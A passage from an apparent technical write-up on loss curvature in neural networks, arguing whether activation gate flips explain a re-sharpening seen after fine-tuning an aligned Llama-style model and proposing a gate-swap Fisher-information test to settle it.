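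Even among key vectors, such an increase would be hard to explain with flips alone. If as many gates open as close, total curvature stays roughly the same. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, 10% to 50% of a layer's units were on, so opening every gate would multiply total curvature by about two to ten. Flips in earlier layers could still contribute indirectly by changing the last layer's inputs.

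Gate flips have a clearer potential role in curvature coupling because γ depends on all of H. In models with smooth activations, many units near zero contribute to the second part of H at once. Dauphin and colleagues found signs that this part matters in image networks. A training penalty that relies on second derivatives improved accuracy with GELU but reduced it with ReLU, although both networks performed equally well without it.

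Researchers could settle the question by extending the gate-swap test. They would compute the fine-tuned model's Fisher information twice, once with its own gates and once with the aligned model's. For Llama's SwiGLU layers, they would have to fix the slope of each smooth gate as well as its output. If the re-sharpening remained with the old gates, changes to the maps alone would be enough to explain it. If it disappeared, gate flips would be part of the cause, and the curvature and partition accounts would partly describe the same mechanism.
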